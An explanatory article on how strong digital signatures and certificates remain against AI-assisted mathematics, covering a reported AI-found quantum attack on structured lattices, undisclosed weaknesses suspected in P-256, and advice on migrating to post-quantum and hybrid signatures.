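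Proof checkers are software and can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean, a popular tool for writing and checking proofs, that made a meaningless proof of the theorem appear correct. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core that Lean relies on to check proofs, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Anthropic and Theorem wrote their proofs for a different tool, Rocq. Still, passing one checker is weaker evidence than it looks, and an important proof is worth checking with a second program.

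Even a complete proof of the certificate rule would have to assume that nobody can work out an authority's private key from its public one. Programmers can prove that their code checks signatures correctly, but how hard those signatures are to forge is a mathematical question that such a proof can't settle.

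## How strong digital signatures remain against AI-assisted mathematics

Certificates and passkeys are only as safe as the private keys behind them. The usual reason for believing that nobody can work out a private key from the public one is that cryptographers have tried for decades and failed. In the week of 30 November 2026, it emerged that AI models had made progress in two areas: a published quantum attack on the type of mathematics meant for the next generation of signatures, and a set of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

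### What a signature scheme promises

A signature scheme has three parts:

1. **Make keys.** This procedure uses random numbers to produce a private key and the matching public key.
2. **Sign.** This takes the private key and a message, and produces a signature.
3. **Verify.** This takes the public key, a message and a signature, and either accepts or rejects.

Verification must accept every signature that the holder of the private key makes properly. Cryptographers define security using a contest in which the attacker knows the public key and can have the holder sign as many messages as the attacker likes. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message the holder never signed. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

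The security definition lets the attacker choose the messages to be signed, as real attackers often can. Customers decide much of what a certificate authority signs, and a site chooses the challenge that a passkey signs. The definition does not count copying an old signature as a forgery, so each login needs a fresh challenge to prevent reuse.

Nobody has proved that the schemes in common use meet this definition. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that for many schemes, cryptographers can prove the weaker claim that anyone who could break the scheme efficiently could also solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. Nobody knows for sure how hard those problems are, and AI could help to find out.

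### Why faster code makes little difference

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. If a scheme has 128 bits of security, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, which is roughly what the largest supercomputers can do if each step is very simple, would need:

2¹²⁸ / 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹³ years

If a coding agent rewrote the attack program to run 1,000 times faster, the attack would still take one machine about 11 billion years, because a speedup of 1,000, or about 2¹⁰, removes only ten of the 128 bits of security. A million such machines running the faster program would need about 11,000 years.

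A better mathematical method can do far more, because it can reduce the exponent. If someone found a method that took 2⁶⁴ steps, the original machine with the original programming would finish in 18 seconds.

An attacker who can't find such a method needs a quantum computer, a flaw in the software or a stolen key. The wolfSSL flaw, for example, let attackers forge certificates without solving the mathematical problem. A model that is good at research mathematics might therefore weaken a sound signature scheme, but skill at writing programs helps little.

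### The signatures in use and their replacements

Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. Elliptic-curve signatures depend on a different problem involving points on a curve. P-256, the most common curve for certificates, has 256-bit private keys but only about 128 bits of security, because the best published attack takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys in steps. A larger curve, P-384, has about 192 bits of security.

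A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody is known to have built one. NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist such a machine. Two of them are signature schemes: ML-DSA, which uses mathematical grids called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which uses hashes.

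| Scheme | What a forger would have to overcome | Would a large quantum computer break it? | Size of one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | A problem about points on a curve | Yes | 64 bytes |
| RSA with a 3,072-bit key | Splitting a number into its prime factors | Yes | 384 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | Problems about structured lattices | No practical attack known | 2,420 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | A hash function | No practical attack known | 7,856 bytes |

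SLH-DSA is the more conservative of the two replacements. In a simple hash-based signature, the signer publishes the hashes of many secret values and later signs a message by revealing some of those values. The message determines which ones. A forger would have to reverse the hash to find the rest. SLH-DSA extends this idea so that one key can sign many messages. It doesn't use lattices, so an attack on lattices would not affect it.

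However, its signatures are more than 100 times as large as those of P-256, and signing is slow. That may be acceptable for a software update, but a browser has to receive several signatures each time it connects to a site. ML-DSA signatures are smaller and quicker to make, so most plans for replacing today's signatures rely on it. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, some systems have begun to use ML-DSA for certificates and software, though it is less widespread than ML-KEM, a related lattice standard that lets two computers agree on a secret encryption key.

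### A new quantum attack on structured lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions when the grid is described in an unhelpful way. ML-DSA and ML-KEM use structured lattices, in which a few numbers generate the whole grid through a repeating pattern. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but the pattern might also help an attacker.

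On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices whose results an internal Claude model had found. The best-known result is a quantum algorithm that exploits a pattern in the lattices. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the most practical earlier attacks make essentially no use of that pattern.

The new attack's advantage lies in how slowly its cost grows. The size of each structured block is called its degree, *n*. With the older attacks, doubling *n* roughly doubles the number of bits of security. With the new one, if the number of blocks stays the same, the bits grow only with the square of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 256 to 512 therefore multiplies them by about:

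(log₂ 512 / log₂ 256)² = (9 / 8)² ≈ 1.27

Doubling the block size would give about 27% more bits of security against this attack, instead of 100% more. For large enough blocks, the new attack must take less computation than the old ones.

The blocks in real systems are far smaller than that. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, began studying the results two weeks before publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The older attacks are also out of reach, but they need far fewer operations than the new one. The higher security levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add blocks but keep *n* at 256, so they don't give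 the new attack the large blocks it needs.

This gap is less reassuring than it looks, because a better method can remove hundreds of bits at once. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future. It leaves open whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break than they already were.

Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. Some other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) similarly argues that AI companies are evidently examining ML-DSA and ML-KEM, and that this is the best attack they have found.

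A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence of security when more effort went into it. Cryptographers would learn very little if a model spent an hour on unstructured lattices and found nothing, but they would learn a lot if many copies had worked for months. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

The official responses were calm. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them much faster. Anthropic was slightly more cautious. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto,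 2026) reports that the company described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

CIRG also wants the transition to continue, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA or elliptic curves than to carry out the new attack. Waiting for a perfect replacement would leave people relying on the weaker systems.

### Undisclosed weaknesses in today's cryptography

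On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. The NSA's statement came two days after the lattice papers, and early coverage, including Otto's, linked it to them.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the threat confirmed by the NCSC is separate from Anthropic's lattice research. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery concerns other algorithms and is "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. He called it new and valid, but declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

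On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement, which said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a line of code won't remove them. The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates.

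It is unclear from the statement whether both companies found the same weaknesses, but two teams succeeded within months of each other, so a third with a similar model might too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. AISI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, but there is no comparable estimate for breaking cryptography.

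Nobody has said publicly how much security the affected algorithms have lost. If a scheme with 128 bits of security turned out to have 100, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to break it. If it had only 80, the same machine would need two weeks. Few organisations have such a machine, so even then the danger would come first from governments rather than ordinary criminals.

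US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which leaves open a threat that is immediate but not widespread. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that this could happen if an attack worked but cost too much for most attackers.

#### Why suspicion falls on P-256

Valsorda thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. NSA told organisations to check their systems for a list of algorithms that includes P-256 and another popular 256-bit curve but not RSA. It also accepts P-384 and RSA temporarily for root certificates. Valsorda suspects the attack runs on ordinary computers, because NSA did not mention progress in building quantum computers, and without such progress a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat.

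Hurst was less convinced by the same list. NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected to see them whether or not there was a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

A later decision by Google supports Valsorda's view. The day after Valsorda's and Hurst's articles were published, the Chrome security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256 from 15 March 2027. Authorities may use P-384 or RSA instead. The change makes little sense as a defence against quantum computers, because one able to break P-256 would probably not be far from breaking P-384 and RSA as well. It makes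 much more sense if P-256 has a weakness that the other two don't share, or share to a lesser degree.

This is still an inference. Google gave no technical reason beyond "increased urgency", and it may simply be following the NSA guidance it cites. The alternatives may not be sound either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

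Hurst (2026) reports in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that uses P-256. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal. For now, Chrome will still accept P-256 for a site's own key. It makes sense to start with the authorities, because someone who could forge an authority's signature could impersonate any site, while breaking a single site's key would expose only that site.

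Many passkeys also use P-256, and Chrome's rule doesn't cover them. A stolen list of the public keys that a service stores is useless to a thief unless the private keys can be calculated from it. There is no public evidence that anyone can do this for P-256.

### Why quick replacement is a defence

A forged signature is useful only while some system still accepts it, so a service can prevent forged logins by changing its signature scheme before an attack becomes practical. Encrypted messages are harder to protect because an attacker can record them today and read them years later, once a method of breaking the encryption exists. Changing the encryption next year won't protect messages sent this year.

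The period of danger is the time it takes to replace a signature algorithm minus the time until an attack on it works. If forging a P-256 signature becomes practical in three years, a company that needs five years to replace P-256 everywhere will be exposed for two years, even if it starts today. If the company has rehearsed the change and needs only six months, it could wait two years to start and still finish in time.

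Replacement usually takes longer than people expect. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to let computers check that an internet address lookup is genuine. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and NIST can still find federal domains without it.

Switching to a new signature algorithm is difficult partly because the old one must also be removed. A browser that trusts both an old root certificate and a new one is still vulnerable to anyone who can forge signatures under the old root. The browser is protected only when it stops accepting the old root, and by then every site that depended on that root needs a new certificate.

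Equipment can be harder to change than software. Many devices check a signature before installing an update, and some have the signature algorithm built into their hardware. Hurst advises buyers to ask how they could change the algorithm. If they would have to replace the circuit board, they can still choose another product. If an algorithm built into hardware fails, an attacker could sign a malicious update, and the owner couldn't safely install a genuine fix through the same update process.

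NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* argues for preparing to change algorithms because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. CIRG gives similar advice and also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A hybrid signature is valid only if both of its parts are, so a forger has to break both schemes. For remote logins to servers, Valsorda recommends a hybrid that pairs ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, with a 256-bit elliptic curve, so the login stays protected if only one of them fails.

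A system that can switch between several algorithms has more code and more ways to go wrong, and attackers may be able to make it use the weakest one. The wolfSSL flaw affected only copies of the library that had additional signature methods turned on. Ryan, writing before NSA's warning, thought hurried changes to lattice systems were more dangerous than the new lattice attack. Organisations can reduce both risks by testing the switch in advance and turning off each old algorithm once nothing needs it.

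Otto reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the US government's deadline for completing the migration forward from 2035 to 2030. The NCSC responded to the US warning by pointing organisations to its existing timetable, under which the most important work should be complete by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier still. They know exactly what they found, and their willingness to take on the expense suggests they don't expect the weaknesses to stay theoretical for long.

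The size of post-quantum signatures will also be a problem for new web certificates. Google plans to support Merkle Tree Certificates in Chrome. With these, an authority signs a large batch of certificates at once, so browsers download fewer signatures. Google expects them to become available early in 2027.

### What a valid signature does not prove

The definition of a secure signature assumes that the attacker doesn't have the private key. Verification can confirm that someone used the key, but not who, so a thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's, however many bits of security the scheme has.

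Google's Chrome and Android security teams have had to deal with such a case at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, after a researcher reported that private keys belonging to eight of its intermediate authorities had been compromised. A thief with such a key can sign certificates that pass the mathematical check. Browsers then have to stop trusting the authority, which also invalidates its legitimate certificates.

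Services also use signing keys for session tokens. In 2023, Microsoft disclosed that a China-based group had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge tokens that let the group read email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. The group didn't need any user's password or phone. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's software let it work for business accounts as well.

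Keeping the private key in protected hardware makes it much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the connected computer may still be able to use the key to sign. Companies can limit the damage by requiring a second person's approval for important signatures, recording every use of the key and replacing it regularly.

The definition also does not cover cases where the owner signs something by mistake. A victim of device code phishing may log in with her own passkey and still give the attacker a session token. A victim of iAuthFlow unknowingly lets the attacker add a passkey, and the service then accepts its signatures. Replacing P-256 with ML-DSA would not stop either attack.
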